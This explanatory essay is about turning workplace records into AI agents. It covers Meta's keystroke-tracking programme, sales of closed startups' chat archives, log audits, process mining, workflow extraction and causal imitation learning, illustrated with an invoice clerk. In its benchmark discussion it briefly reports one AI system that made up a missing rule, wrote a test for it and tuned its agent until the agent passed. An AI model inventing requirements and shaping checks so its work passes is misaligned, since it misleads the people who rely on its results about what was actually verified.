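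In the accounts office, software could list the 40 payments that went against the manual, but the list would not show whether the clerk was careless, dishonest or sensible. The software would also miss the 20 held invoices, which look compliant even though the clerk decided those too by phoning the buyer first, a habit the manual appears to forbid. Workaround detection is therefore a good way to choose which cases to ask about, but the cases it doesn't flag may still have departed from the manual.

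### What companies collect now

Meta has made the best-documented attempt to record office work to train AI. In April 2026 it told US employees that it would install a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the tool captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots.

The stated purpose of the tracking was modest. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Reuters report of a memo about helping models with things they did badly, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson told Roytburg that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Recordings of clicks and keystrokes are a sensible source for learning how to operate software, but a much less promising one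 for learning when to pay an invoice.

But Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also wrote of a future in which agents "primarily do the work". The tool collected more than clicks. According to TechSpot, internal documents reviewed by Reuters cover more than 200 apps and websites and show that the tool captured the contents of emails and messages. Meta's FAQ for staff confirmed that this included messages exchanged with colleagues abroad, although the company said it meant to study how people interact with software, not what they write. An analysis by employees also listed code changes, browsing history and the clipboard. One employee thought the real aim was "an AI that knows which dropdown to click, what to select". A Meta spokesperson called these claims "fundamentally inaccurate" without addressing the technical points. The longer list is therefore still in dispute, though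 the capture of message contents is well established.

Employees objected at once. They worried that the tool would pick up passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In the week of the announcement, Meta also said it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. When somebody asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that there was no way to do so on a work laptop. By early June, staff could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026).

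Later that month Meta suspended the programme altogether. Employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to people inside the company, according to a security notice described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The material included private conversations. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a timeline compiled from news reports, dates the discovery to 18 June and the suspension to 22 June. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that in September the programme was still suspended, more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against it, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned.

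Nobody outside Meta seems to know whether the company trained a model on the recordings. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports that Meta has not explained how it used them. Token Runner found contradictory accounts and declined to take a side. The most informative evidence is an interview with Bosworth, covered in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. Bosworth said that a researcher "working downstream with that data" had put it in the wrong place, and that it had already been transformed by then. So Meta had begun processing the recordings by June, but this doesn't show that it trained a model on them, let alone that a model improved.

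Accounts of the opt-outs conflict too. Bosworth said Meta widened them a couple of weeks after launch, once it realized it was collecting too much of the same thing, and described the result as an "infinite pause". Reports from June date the 30-minute pauses to about six weeks after launch, following weeks of protest. Both reasons may have played a part, but the protest fits the dates better.

Bosworth's technical point is a good one, whatever part it played in the decision. He said variety matters far more than a high volume of the same thing, which "gets collapsed into one example, basically". In the accounts office, 940 matching invoices teach little more than the first few dozen, and the 60 mismatches contain nearly all the variety. A pause button tends to remove the unusual material, because people press it when something sensitive comes up, and in departments such as personnel or legal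 the sensitive cases are often the exceptions. A company that offers pauses, as it should, could log when and in which application people use them, so it knows where the gaps are.

Archives of closed startups contain work by people who didn't know anyone would train AI on it. beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* reproduces part of a Forbes report on cielo24, a transcription and captioning company that sold thirteen years of Slack chat messages, tickets from the task tracker Jira, emails and Google Drive files when it shut down. Its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, said the company received "hundreds of thousands of dollars". SimpleClosure, a firm that helps companies close, handled the shutdown and is setting up a marketplace called Asset Hub for such sales.

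Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that SimpleClosure told Forbes it had processed nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders. If the total is not far above $1 million, the average is about $10,000 per deal, and cielo24's sale may account for a large share of the total. Most sellers probably got much less than cielo24 did. The marketplace also sells code, so the figures don't give a price for chats alone.

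"Training data" only loosely describes what buyers want, because much of the demand comes from developers building simulated workplaces, which the industry calls reinforcement learning gyms. In a gym, an agent attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock holding company of this kind, told Forbes that developers need the noise of real workplaces to test their models accurately. An archive used this way supplies the setting, including its half-finished threads and misnamed files, but someone still has to write the tasks and decide what counts as success. Neither article names a buyer or a model that learned from a particular archive.

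Landymore asks whether the practices of a company that failed are the best preparation for business. This hardly matters if the records are used only to build a simulated workplace, since even a failing company can pay its invoices correctly. It matters more if a developer treats what the staff did as the right answer, because an archive rarely marks which decisions were mistakes. A simulated workplace also needs substitutes for the people who worked there. An accounts office rebuilt from its chats and logs would need a simulated buyer to answer the phone, but nobody recorded most of what the real buyer knew.

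Privacy protection removes more information from the records. SimpleClosure says it removes personally identifiable information before a sale, though Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Forbes that such data concerns "identifiable people", and a data seller warned that poorly anonymized material could leak into a model's output. But thorough removal can also hide who knows what, which is much of what a newcomer learns from a chat archive. If software replaces every name with the same placeholder, an agent can read that someone in purchasing sorted out the freight charges but can't tell that the same person did it every time. Consistent pseudonyms would keep that information but somewhat raise the risk that a reader identifies the person.

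Other companies use people's output directly. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors, through the data firm Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material. A finished spreadsheet shows the standard its maker worked to, but not the versions they rejected. *When workers become ‘skills’* (Qian and Yu, 2026), citing the business magazine Caixin, notes that firms in China have reportedly used former employees' chats and documents to train "digital workers" that continue their tasks. The paper gives no results, so this is evidence that companies are trying the approach, not that it works.

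### Auditing a log

A company can measure what its log leaves out by reviewing 20 to 30 cases with the people who handled them, which takes about a day.

1. Divide last month's cases into groups according to what the log shows, and draw some at random from each group.
2. Ask the person who handled each case to describe what they did before they see the log. Then go through the rows together, and ask about every gap and about anything they considered doing but didn't.
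3. Ask anyone else who was involved, separately.
4. List the decisions in each case and the grounds for each. A ground is a fact or judgement that would have changed the decision if it had been different.
5. Have an outsider look for each ground in the log, and then in the other records that the agent will have.
6. Count the decisions whose grounds are missing, group by group.

The groups are necessary because exceptions are rare. A random sample of 30 invoices would contain fewer than two mismatches on average, and about one sample in six would contain none (0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.16). The accounts office should instead take ten matching invoices, ten mismatches that the clerk paid and ten that the clerk held. The outsider matters because someone who knows the office will read missing facts into the record, as Garfinkel's coders did.

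Suppose the office counts one decision per invoice, whether and when to pay, and gets these results:

| Group | Invoices a month | Audited | Grounds in the log | Grounds only in email | Grounds in no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, paid | 940 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Mismatch, paid | 40 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Mismatch, held | 20 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The log lacks the grounds for 21 of the 30 sampled decisions, but that 70 percent overstates the problem for the whole office, because mismatches make up a much larger share of the sample than of a normal month. Scaling each group up to its real size gives 94 + 40 + 20 = 154 invoices out of 1,000, or about 15 percent. The 94 comes from a single matching invoice, which the clerk held for a day because the buyer mentioned in the corridor that some of the goods were damaged. The true number could be anywhere from two or three to over 400, so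 the office should audit more matching invoices before relying on it. The result for mismatches is much firmer, because if the log held the grounds for 10 or more of the 60, a sample like this would miss all of them less than 5 percent of the time.

The buyer wrote each of the six emails after the clerk phoned, to confirm the answer given on the call. An analyst could use the emails afterwards to understand these decisions, but an agent that waited for such an email without asking the buyer anything would never receive one. The auditor should therefore check when each ground in a record was added and what prompted it.

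The office can then deal with the gaps one at a time, by letting the agent question the buyers, leaving mismatches to the clerk, or adding a box for the reason to the payment screen. The box is easy to add, but people will fill it in for their own purposes, as the clinic's staff did. If it offers a menu, the clerk may choose "Approved by buyer" every time, which is true but leaves out the rush delivery. After a month, the office should repeat the audit on a few cases to see whether the new entries would mean anything to an outsider.

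Reconstruction is also unreliable because people forget, tidy up their reasons, and may hold things back if they expect to lose their jobs. The auditor can check for these problems by sitting with the clerk for a morning and noting each call as it happens. The audit's sample of 20 mismatches can also miss rare reasons. A reason behind a tenth of mismatches has about an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once, but one that comes up once a year has only about a 3 percent chance. And the clerk can only report what the clerk noticed. If nobody told the clerk about a return, the payment will look correct in both the log and the clerk's account. To catch that, the auditor has to ask the buyer about some of the invoices that looked fine.

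## Extracting the procedure without discarding the exceptions

An audit finds knowledge that is missing from a company's records. The company can also lose recorded knowledge, because software that turns records into a procedure tends to keep common cases and drop rare ones. In the accounts office, the software might drop the 60 mismatched invoices.

### From a log to a diagram

Process mining begins by sorting the log's rows into cases. Each invoice is one case, so the software collects all the rows for invoice 4417 and puts them in time order. Cases with the same sequence of steps form a variant.

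The analyst first has to decide which rows count as the same step. The second row for invoice 4417 reads "Amount differs from purchase order by $150". If the software uses that whole text as the step's name, an invoice that is $90 too high follows a different variant, and the 60 mismatches could split into 60 variants of one case each. So the analyst renames all such rows "Mismatch", which leaves three variants.

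The software then counts how often one step comes directly after another in the same case. *Discovering Process Maps from Event Streams* (2018) gives the example of a case that runs "Create Fine, Send Bill, Process Payment, Close Case", which contains three such pairs. The invoice log contains five different ones:

| Step | Next step | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice received | Match | 940 |
| Invoice received | Mismatch | 60 |
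| Match | Payment approved | 940 |
| Mismatch | Payment approved | 40 |
| Mismatch | Payment held | 20 |

Finally, the software draws the steps as boxes and the pairs as arrows, with a count beside each arrow. The result is a directly-follows graph, or process map. Most tools can produce more detailed diagrams, but according to Wil van der Aalst, a pioneer of process mining, analysts and managers mostly use this one to get a first impression.

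The graph is easy to compute even for a huge log, but it keeps only pairs of steps, so it can show routes that no case took. Suppose the clerk emails the buyer after paying a mismatched invoice but not after paying a matching one. The graph would have an arrow from "Payment approved" to "Email sent" but wouldn't show that only mismatched invoices follow it.

Real logs have far more than three variants. A graph of everything in them is usually what *Graph-based process mining* (2020) calls a spaghetti model, which people can't make sense of. Analysts therefore filter the log first, or remove the rare steps and arrows from the finished graph, which *An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (2020) describes as a common treatment. Some tools have a slider for this. According to *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017), such filters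 are based on the assumption that a step with only a few occurrences gives too little evidence of how it relates to the others.

### What a filter does to the invoices

Suppose the analyst drops every variant that makes up less than a chosen share of the cases.

| Variant | Invoices | Share | 5 percent cutoff | 3 percent cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, pay | 940 | 94% | Kept | Kept |
| Mismatch, pay | 40 | 4% | Removed | Kept |
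| Mismatch, hold | 20 | 2% | Removed | Removed |

The 3 percent cutoff does more damage than the 5 percent cutoff, even though it keeps 98 percent of the invoices instead of 94. The 5 percent cutoff removes both mismatch paths, so the diagram shows an office where every invoice matches. An agent following it has no instruction for a mismatch and may stop or ask. The 3 percent cutoff keeps "mismatch, pay" but removes "mismatch, hold", so its diagram shows payment as the only step after a mismatch. An agent following that diagram pays the 20 invoices a month that the clerk would have held.

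Filtering arrows instead of variants gives a different result again. With a cutoff of 50 invoices, the arrow into "Mismatch" stays, because 60 invoices follow it, but both arrows out of it disappear. The diagram then has a dead end, which is ugly but useful because it shows that something is missing.

When the goal is to instruct an agent, it makes more sense to count each arrow as a share of the cases that reach the step where it starts. Only 2 percent of invoices end in "Payment held", but a third of mismatches do, so any reasonable cutoff would keep that arrow. This method keeps choices that are common at a rarely reached step, but it can still remove a choice that is rare even there, such as the one mismatch in fifty that the clerk sends to the lawyers.

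Some filters remove frequent steps too. *Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* is mainly about "chaotic" activities, which can happen at any point in a case and so break up the pairs of steps that the software counts. Removing them makes the diagram cleaner. But if the office's software let the clerk add a comment at any time, "Comment added" would probably be one of the activities removed, and it might be the only step in the log that leads to a reason.

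When only people used these diagrams, an oversimplified one did limited harm, since somebody who knew the work could fill in the rest. But software can now execute them too. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts diagrams in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes, into workflows that agents run. At each branching point, the software tests a condition and picks one of the outgoing paths, so it can't pick a path that a filter has removed.

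### Workflows from conversations

Researchers have also tried extracting procedures from chats, because chats contain more reasons than event logs do. The Salesforce study *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measures the losses best. It used ABCD, a set of conversations in which people played customers and support staff. The staff had written workflows to follow, so the researchers could hide those workflows from a model, have it reconstruct them from the conversations, and compare the results with the originals. They chose 21 complicated types of request, such as returning a stained item or querying a mysterious fee.

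The researchers first selected typical conversations. A small language model reduced each conversation to what the customer wanted, the details the customer gave and the steps the staff member took. Another model turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each type of request, they averaged the embeddings and took the conversations closest to the average. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, did best with 75 conversations, and every model they tried did worse when given all the conversations.

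The researchers then used question-and-answer prompting, because a model that is simply asked for a workflow tends to produce a rigid sequence with few conditions. The model first wrote an exchange between a "Guide", who asks about each decision point, and an "Implementer", who answers from the conversations. The Guide might ask what comes next if there is a system error and if there isn't. The model then used this exchange to write the workflow.

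To test the result, they split each true workflow into all its possible paths. The workflow for a mysterious fee has ten paths, depending on the customer's membership level, whether the company's system had made an error, and whether the customer gives a name or an account number. For each path, one chatbot played the customer and another followed the extracted workflow. A model then judged whether the conversation ended as it would have under the true workflow, and its verdicts agreed closely with human judges' verdicts. The score is the percentage of paths that ended correctly, averaged over request types.

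GPT-4o's workflows scored 46.74 percent on the human conversations with a plain request and 58.55 percent with question-and-answer prompting. A chatbot that followed the true workflows scored 96.93 percent, so most of the shortfall came from errors in extracting the workflows rather than in following them. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score of any model on the human conversations, at 61.20 percent.

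GPT-4o scored much higher, 86.53 percent, on synthetic conversations in which a language model had strictly followed the workflows. Choubey and colleagues attribute this to the absence of human error. It may also have helped that they generated two synthetic conversations for every path, so no path was rare.

Choosing diverse conversations did worse than choosing typical ones, which is the most relevant result for exceptions. To choose diverse conversations, the researchers discarded the least typical tenth, started with the most unusual one left, and kept adding whichever was furthest from those already chosen. This method should find rare branches, but it also picks up many conversations in which staff made mistakes, and the models wrote those mistakes into the workflow. By GPT-4o's count, staff skipped, merged or reordered workflow steps in 28.57 percent of the human conversations.

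This is good evidence that rare behaviour is noisy, but the design of the data makes it look noisier than it is in many offices. In ABCD the written workflow is correct by definition, so every departure from it is a mistake, whereas the clerk's 40 departures from the manual each month in the accounts office are correct. A method that favours typical cases cannot distinguish the two situations.

Even with typical conversations, the models lost branches. Where a workflow let the customer give a full name or an account ID, they often kept only one of the two, which blocks five of the ten paths in the workflow for the mysterious fee. They also dropped conditions. Staff were supposed to ask for the membership level only if there was no system error, but the models often had them ask every customer. For requests about shipping, most of the models had staff look up the shipping status in the system,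 when the true workflow was to ask the customer. They made this mistake with the error-free conversations too, so Choubey and colleagues attribute it to the models' built-in knowledge of how such things usually work.

### Later results

These models are old now. Scores from later studies show where extraction still fails, but not how far it has improved, because those studies use different tests.

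Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, worked at a much larger scale, with about 350,000 real transcripts from customers of Dialpad, a business phone company. A model extracted the steps from each call, and software sorted the calls into 858 clusters. For each cluster, a model wrote one set of instructions from at most ten transcripts. A model then removed the poor sets and experts checked the rest, which left 80. When GPT-5.4 followed these instructions in simulated calls, it passed 45.0 percent of the time on average, with figures from five AI judges ranging from 33.8 to 58.6 percent.

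A path that occurs in 2 percent of a cluster's calls, like the held invoices, has about an 18 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of ten transcripts. The test couldn't reveal a missing path, because a model generated the simulated calls from the finished instructions, and anything left out of those was also left out of the test. The 45.0 percent therefore measures how well GPT-5.4 follows the instructions and doesn't account for what was lost in extraction.

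*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), from the company Sierra and Princeton University, tests how well AI systems can build a customer-service agent from a simulated business's handbooks, transcripts, spreadsheets and emails. In some tasks, the systems can also question a simulated client. The best system, Claude Opus 5, built agents that handled 23.9 percent of the test conversations correctly. Agents that an expert built with a model's help handled 82.2 percent correctly, but the expert already knew the rules that the AI systems had to find.

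Some of the failures came from overspending or faulty connections to the business's software, but the largest losses came from rules that the systems never read. In the biggest banking tasks, each system opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files and relied on keyword searches for the rest. Keyword searches are a poor way to find exceptions, because someone who doesn't know that an exception exists won't know which word to search for. Every rule was in the files or in the client's answers, so more reading or more questions could have prevented these losses, unlike the loss of the accounts office's missing phone calls. One system couldn't find a slide deck that its records referred to, so it made up the rule, wrote a test for it, and adjusted its agent until the agent passed.

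### Turning a coworker into a skill file

Instead of a procedure that many people follow, a company may want to keep what one person knows, especially if that person is about to leave. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, present an open-source program for this from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It works in four steps:

1. The user names the coworker and supplies material, such as Slack chats, emails, design documents and screenshots.
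2. A language model goes through the material twice. One pass looks for how the person works, including procedures, standards, rules of thumb and lessons from past incidents. The other looks for how the person communicates.
3. The program writes the two sets of findings into separate text files that people can edit, and combines them into a skill file that an agent can load. An agent can also load only the half about work.
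4. Users correct the result in ordinary language, for example by writing "she would push back here". The program changes the file and keeps the old version in case the correction was a mistake.

For an engineer who reviews code, the file might have an agent check authentication, input validation and the handling of sensitive data before smaller matters. Writing this down is sensible, and a colleague can read it and disagree.

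Zhou and colleagues have not tested whether a skill file catches the problems the engineer would catch, whether corrections improve it without breaking something else, or whether it improves anybody's work. They describe the software and how people have used it. In late May 2026, its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, and its code repository had about 18,500 stars, which are roughly bookmarks. They say these numbers measure distribution, not performance.

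The closest test is *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026), which builds similar files from the published work of well-known experts. Given such a file, an agent correctly answered all 20 questions about obscure things the experts had said. Without the source material, it got at most 10. However, Kassis wrote the questions from the same sources as the files, and an agent with a simple keyword search of those sources got 15 to 17. Whether the files improve judgement remains unclear. In engineering tasks with planted problems, agents found 94 to 97 percent of them with or without a file, so the tasks were too easy to show a benefit. When the agent could choose whether to open the file, it did so in only 5 of 16 runs.

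A file about one person also covers only part of a routine. The accounts clerk's chats might show when to call a buyer, but they would include what the buyer knows about rush deliveries only by accident. A correction such as "she would push back here" has to come from somebody who knows her well, so the office should build and correct the file before she leaves. The chats do preserve exceptions that a frequency filter would delete from a log, but a file made from them is likely to overstate those exceptions because chats overrepresent difficult cases. An analyst who has both the chats and the log can use the log to check how common each exception is.

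### Telling exceptions from mistakes

Some rare paths are mistakes. Suppose that a year's log of about 12,000 invoices includes three that the clerk approved for payment twice. Any frequency filter would remove them. If they are duplicate payments, removing them helps, because the agent shouldn't learn to pay twice. But the office can't tell from the count alone whether they are. A filter is useful for producing a readable overview, but the office shouldn't use it to determine what the agent will do, and should keep a list of everything it removes.

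One way to sort that list is by outcome. In *WISE-Flow*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with the logs of AI agents that had attempted the same customer-service tasks several times. They divided the attempts into clean successes, successes after an error, and failures, and had a language model compare a clean success with one of the others to find the difference that mattered. The model then wrote a workflow that lists what has to be true before each action. The mistakes are useful because a failed attempt can reveal a condition that was met, but never stated, in the successful ones.

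In one set of tests, agents with these workflows succeeded without any errors along the way in 85 percent of attempts, compared with 72 percent for agents given the raw logs and 60 percent for agents with no past experience. When the researchers left error messages and other software responses out of the log, overall success fell from 93.5 to 89.6 percent. These agents were repeating tasks that the workflows came from, which makes the job easier. On a harder telecom test, the workflows raised the success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46 to 56 percent but didn't raise that of a Qwen model.

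An office rarely gets such clear feedback. The accounts software shows no error when the clerk pays too much. The analyst can look for later traces, such as a refund from the supplier, a corrected invoice or a complaint. If two of the three invoices with double approvals led to refunds, those two were probably mistakes. But a supplier who keeps quiet about an overpayment leaves no trace. The analyst can also misread good outcomes. The 40 mismatches that the clerk paid turned out fine because the buyers had agreed to the extra charges. That agreement is a confounder missing from the log, so the good outcomes are no reason to pay the other 20.

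Cost is a better guide than frequency to which rare variants to examine first. A rough measure is the number of cases multiplied by the cost of getting one wrong. Suppose wrongly holding an invoice costs the office $20 in phone calls and annoyance, wrongly paying a mismatch costs $150, and a duplicate payment costs $2,000.

| Rare variant | Cases a year | Cost of one error | Cost if the agent gets them all wrong |
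|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, hold | 240 | $150 | $36,000 |
| Mismatch, pay | 480 | $20 | $9,600 |
| Approved twice | 3 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

"Mismatch, hold" moves to the top of the list, although it is half as common as "mismatch, pay". The double approvals also make the list, which they would not have done on frequency alone, with only three cases in 12,000. The costs are guesses, and the office should guess high for any error it can't undo. The ranking also doesn't show which variants are right.

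To tell which cases were mistakes and which were proper exceptions, the analyst has to ask the people who handled them. Starting from the top of the list, the analyst can show them a few cases of each variant and ask what they noticed and what the next person should do. For the double approvals, the clerk might say that two were slips and that in the third the supplier had agreed to payment in two instalments. So a single variant can contain both mistakes and a proper exception, and the agent needs a rule about the agreement with the supplier, which isn't in the sequence of steps.

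In the *τ^τ-Bench* tasks where only the client knew some of the requirements, AI systems that never asked the client anything built agents that scored 0.16 out of 1 on average, while systems that asked four or more questions built agents that averaged 0.50. This is some evidence that asking helps, though the systems that asked may also have been more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Written procedures also need to be questioned, since they can omit exceptions. In *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026), a developer had to add handling for unusual cases that the original SOPs left out.

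A large company may have hundreds of rare variants, too many to ask about one by one. Many will differ only in trivial ways, such as whether a comment came before or after the approval, and the analyst can group those. The analyst then labels each group as an exception to copy, with the condition that calls for it, a mistake to avoid, a fault in the log, or unknown. The agent should pass anything that looks like an unknown variant to a person. Its instructions should also include the mistakes. A warning that approving an invoice twice is usually a mistake, unless the supplier has agreed to instalments, is more useful to the agent than a diagram that leaves out second approvals.

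## Training an agent on recorded decisions

A company can train a model directly on what its staff did in each recorded case instead of extracting a written procedure. The model learns from all the rare variants in the records, so nobody has to decide which ones belong in the instructions. But people can't read the trained model to check it for gaps.

### What behavior cloning optimizes

Behavior cloning treats each recorded decision as something to predict. The model is a policy, π, which gives every possible action *a* a probability in every situation *s*. Training adjusts the model's numbers, θ, to minimize the average over all recorded decisions of

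−log π_θ(*a* | *s*)

This penalty is zero if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the average covers only situations the expert got into, which causes trouble in longer tasks.

The invoice log contains two situations, "match" and "mismatch". The clerk paid every matching invoice, so the model learns to pay those with a probability close to 1. For mismatches, let *p* be the probability of paying. The total penalty is −40 log *p* − 20 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 40/60, or two thirds. A perfectly trained clone pays each mismatch with that probability, because the 60 cases look identical in its data.

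The agent's errors depend on how the software turns probabilities into actions. If it always picks the likelier action, the agent pays all 60 mismatches, including the 20 it should hold. If it picks at random in the learned proportions, it wrongly holds a third of the 40 it should pay and wrongly pays two thirds of the 20, which makes about 27 errors. The table uses the earlier guesses that each wrong payment costs $150 and each wrong hold costs $20.

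| What the agent does with mismatches | Agreement with the clerk | Wrongly paid | Wrongly held | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 98.0% | 20 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Pays two thirds at random | 97.3% | 13.3 | 13.3 | $2,267 |
| Always holds, as the manual says | 96.0% | 0 | 40 | $800 |

Of the three policies, the one that agrees with the clerk most often is also the most expensive, so a developer who chose by agreement with the log would choose the worst one.

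The office could still use the learned probability by having the agent pass a decision to the clerk whenever neither action has a probability above, say, 95 percent. That would catch all 60 mismatches, but not the invoice that matches its order even though the buyer has sent the goods back, because the model gives the wrong action a probability near 100 percent.

### When imitation can succeed

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a learner can match an expert who has information the learner lacks. In their example, a drone records motorway traffic. It captures the positions and speeds of the cars, *Z*, and a driver's acceleration, *X*, but not the tail light of the car in front, *L*, which the driver also watches.

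They reduce each variable to 0 or 1. *Z* and *L* are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right action is 1 if *Z* and *L* are equal and 0 if they differ. The driver always chooses correctly and scores 1. In the recordings, though, the driver chose 1 half the time regardless of *Z*, so a clone that reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly picks 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. It scores 0.5 on average, however many recordings it learns from.

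The general result uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Call the result *Y*, and assume that nobody recorded it. Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the recorded data, a policy π such that

P(*Y* | do(π)) = P(*Y*)

in every possible world that fits the diagram. Here do(π) means putting the policy in charge in place of the expert, so the equation requires the results to be distributed just as they were under the expert. They prove that this is possible if and only if the learner has access to some set of variables *Z* for which

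*Y* ⊥ *X* | *Z* in the diagram without the arrows that leave *X*.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The condition requires that, apart from the action's own effect on the result, the expert's choice of action gives no information about the result beyond what *Z* provides. If the condition holds, the learner can copy how often the expert took each action for each value of *Z*.

In the accounts office, *X* is paying or holding, and *Y* is whether the company ends up paying what it owes. If an analyst knows only that an invoice was a mismatch and then learns that the clerk paid it, the analyst should think it much more likely that the buyer had agreed to the charge, and so that the company owed the money. The condition fails because the buyer's answer affects both the clerk's action and the result. If the office recorded that answer where the agent could see it before deciding, *Z* would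 include it and the condition would hold.

A factor missing from the log is harmless if it affects only the action. Suppose the clerk pays some invoices before lunch and others after, depending on which folder is on top. The log doesn't record the reason for the order, but the order doesn't affect the result. An office auditing its log can therefore ignore any missing factor that has no effect of its own on the result.

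A clone may still do well if the test fails, but the diagram can't guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues show that imitation is sometimes still possible if the data includes an intermediate outcome through which the action has its whole effect. The learner can then look for a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of that outcome. The invoice log stops at "Payment approved" and records no such outcome. They also show that, in general, a policy's value can't be computed from records that omit the result. From the log alone, the office can measure how often the clone agrees with the clerk, but not how much money the clone will lose.

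Adding columns to the data can make a clone worse. In another driving test, Zhang and colleagues gave the learner an extra column recording the braking of a car in the left lane. That driver braked partly because of the same tail light and partly because of the weather, which also affected the result. The distance between the learner's results and the expert's, where 0 means identical, was 0.29 for a clone that used the column and 0.002 for a learner that ignored it.

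The learner can sometimes infer a missing signal from its causes. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), a driver reacts to car horns that the learner can't hear. A learner with front, rear and side cameras can still match the driver, because the positions of the cars determine when a horn sounds. Without the side cameras, its score drops to 0.5. Similarly, the invoice agent might infer that a rush charge is legitimate from a contract setting the rate and a shipping record showing next-day delivery, even if nobody recorded the call.

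Kumor and colleagues also found that a later action can make up for an earlier one that the learner can't imitate. If the office sends money only on Fridays, and somebody checks the agent's approvals with the buyers on Thursday, a wrong approval on Monday does no damage.

Hidden factors may also matter only in some situations. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driver whose speed depends on a speed limit missing from the data. In heavy traffic nobody can reach the limit, so a clone can copy the driver. The accounts office could likewise train an agent on matching invoices and leave mismatches to the clerk. It would first have to check that decisions on matching invoices don't depend on hidden grounds, as one in ten did in the imagined audit. The paper also proves that deciding whether a clone can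 copy the expert is NP-hard in general, so it may be impractical to compute for complicated diagrams.

### Factors the expert sees and factors nobody sees

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes information that only the expert has from disturbances that the expert doesn't know about either. In its airline pricing example, experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, which isn't in the data. Operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin, then change the actual price. A learner should try to recover the experts' knowledge of the season but shouldn't copy the effect of the costs.

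The accounts office could have both kinds. The clerk knows what the buyer said. Suppose the treasury department also delays some approved payments when cash is short, and the software logs each delay as "Payment held". The clerk may never find out. A clone trained on the log would learn to hold invoices, even though these delays had nothing to do with the invoices themselves.

Shao and colleagues write the recorded action at step *t* as

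*a*ₜ = π_E(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) + *n*ₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, *o*ₜ is what only the expert observes, and *n*ₜ is the disturbance. The learner has the history *h*ₜ, meaning all earlier situations and actions plus the current situation. The best it can do is estimate what the expert would intend on average given that history. If it simply clones the recorded actions, it learns

E[*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ] = E[π_E(*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) | *h*ₜ] + E[*n*ₜ | *h*ₜ].

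The first term on the right is the estimate the agent should learn. The second is an error that doesn't average out, because the disturbance has also affected the situations in the history.

Their solution assumes that disturbances at least *k* steps apart are unrelated. The history up to step *t* − *k* then can't predict the current disturbance, though it may still help predict the current situation. So they look for a policy π whose errors average zero given that older history:

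E[*a*ₜ − π(*h*ₜ) | *h*ₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The algorithm uses the older history as what economists call an instrumental variable. It first learns to simulate the last *k* steps from that history, then trains the policy on the simulated steps.

In a simulated version of the airline problem, cloning did about as badly as acting at random, whether or not the clone used the history. The new method came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as *k* grew. At *k* = 20 it did little better than a method that ignored the seasons, because a history that ended 20 steps earlier contained little about the current season. The method also requires disturbances that add to the action, which suits prices better than a choice between paying and holding. Users generally can't verify their choice of *k* from the data.

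The more useful lesson for office work concerns *o*ₜ. An agent can infer what the expert knows from earlier steps only if that knowledge has already affected them. Last week's prices contain information about the season because a season lasts longer than a week. Similarly, if a supplier is on a rush contract all quarter, the clerk will have paid its last five mismatched invoices, and an agent with access to those cases can reasonably expect the sixth to be fine to pay. But a one-off agreement between a buyer and a supplier, like the one behind invoice 4417, doesn't affect any earlier cases, so the agent can't infer it from them.

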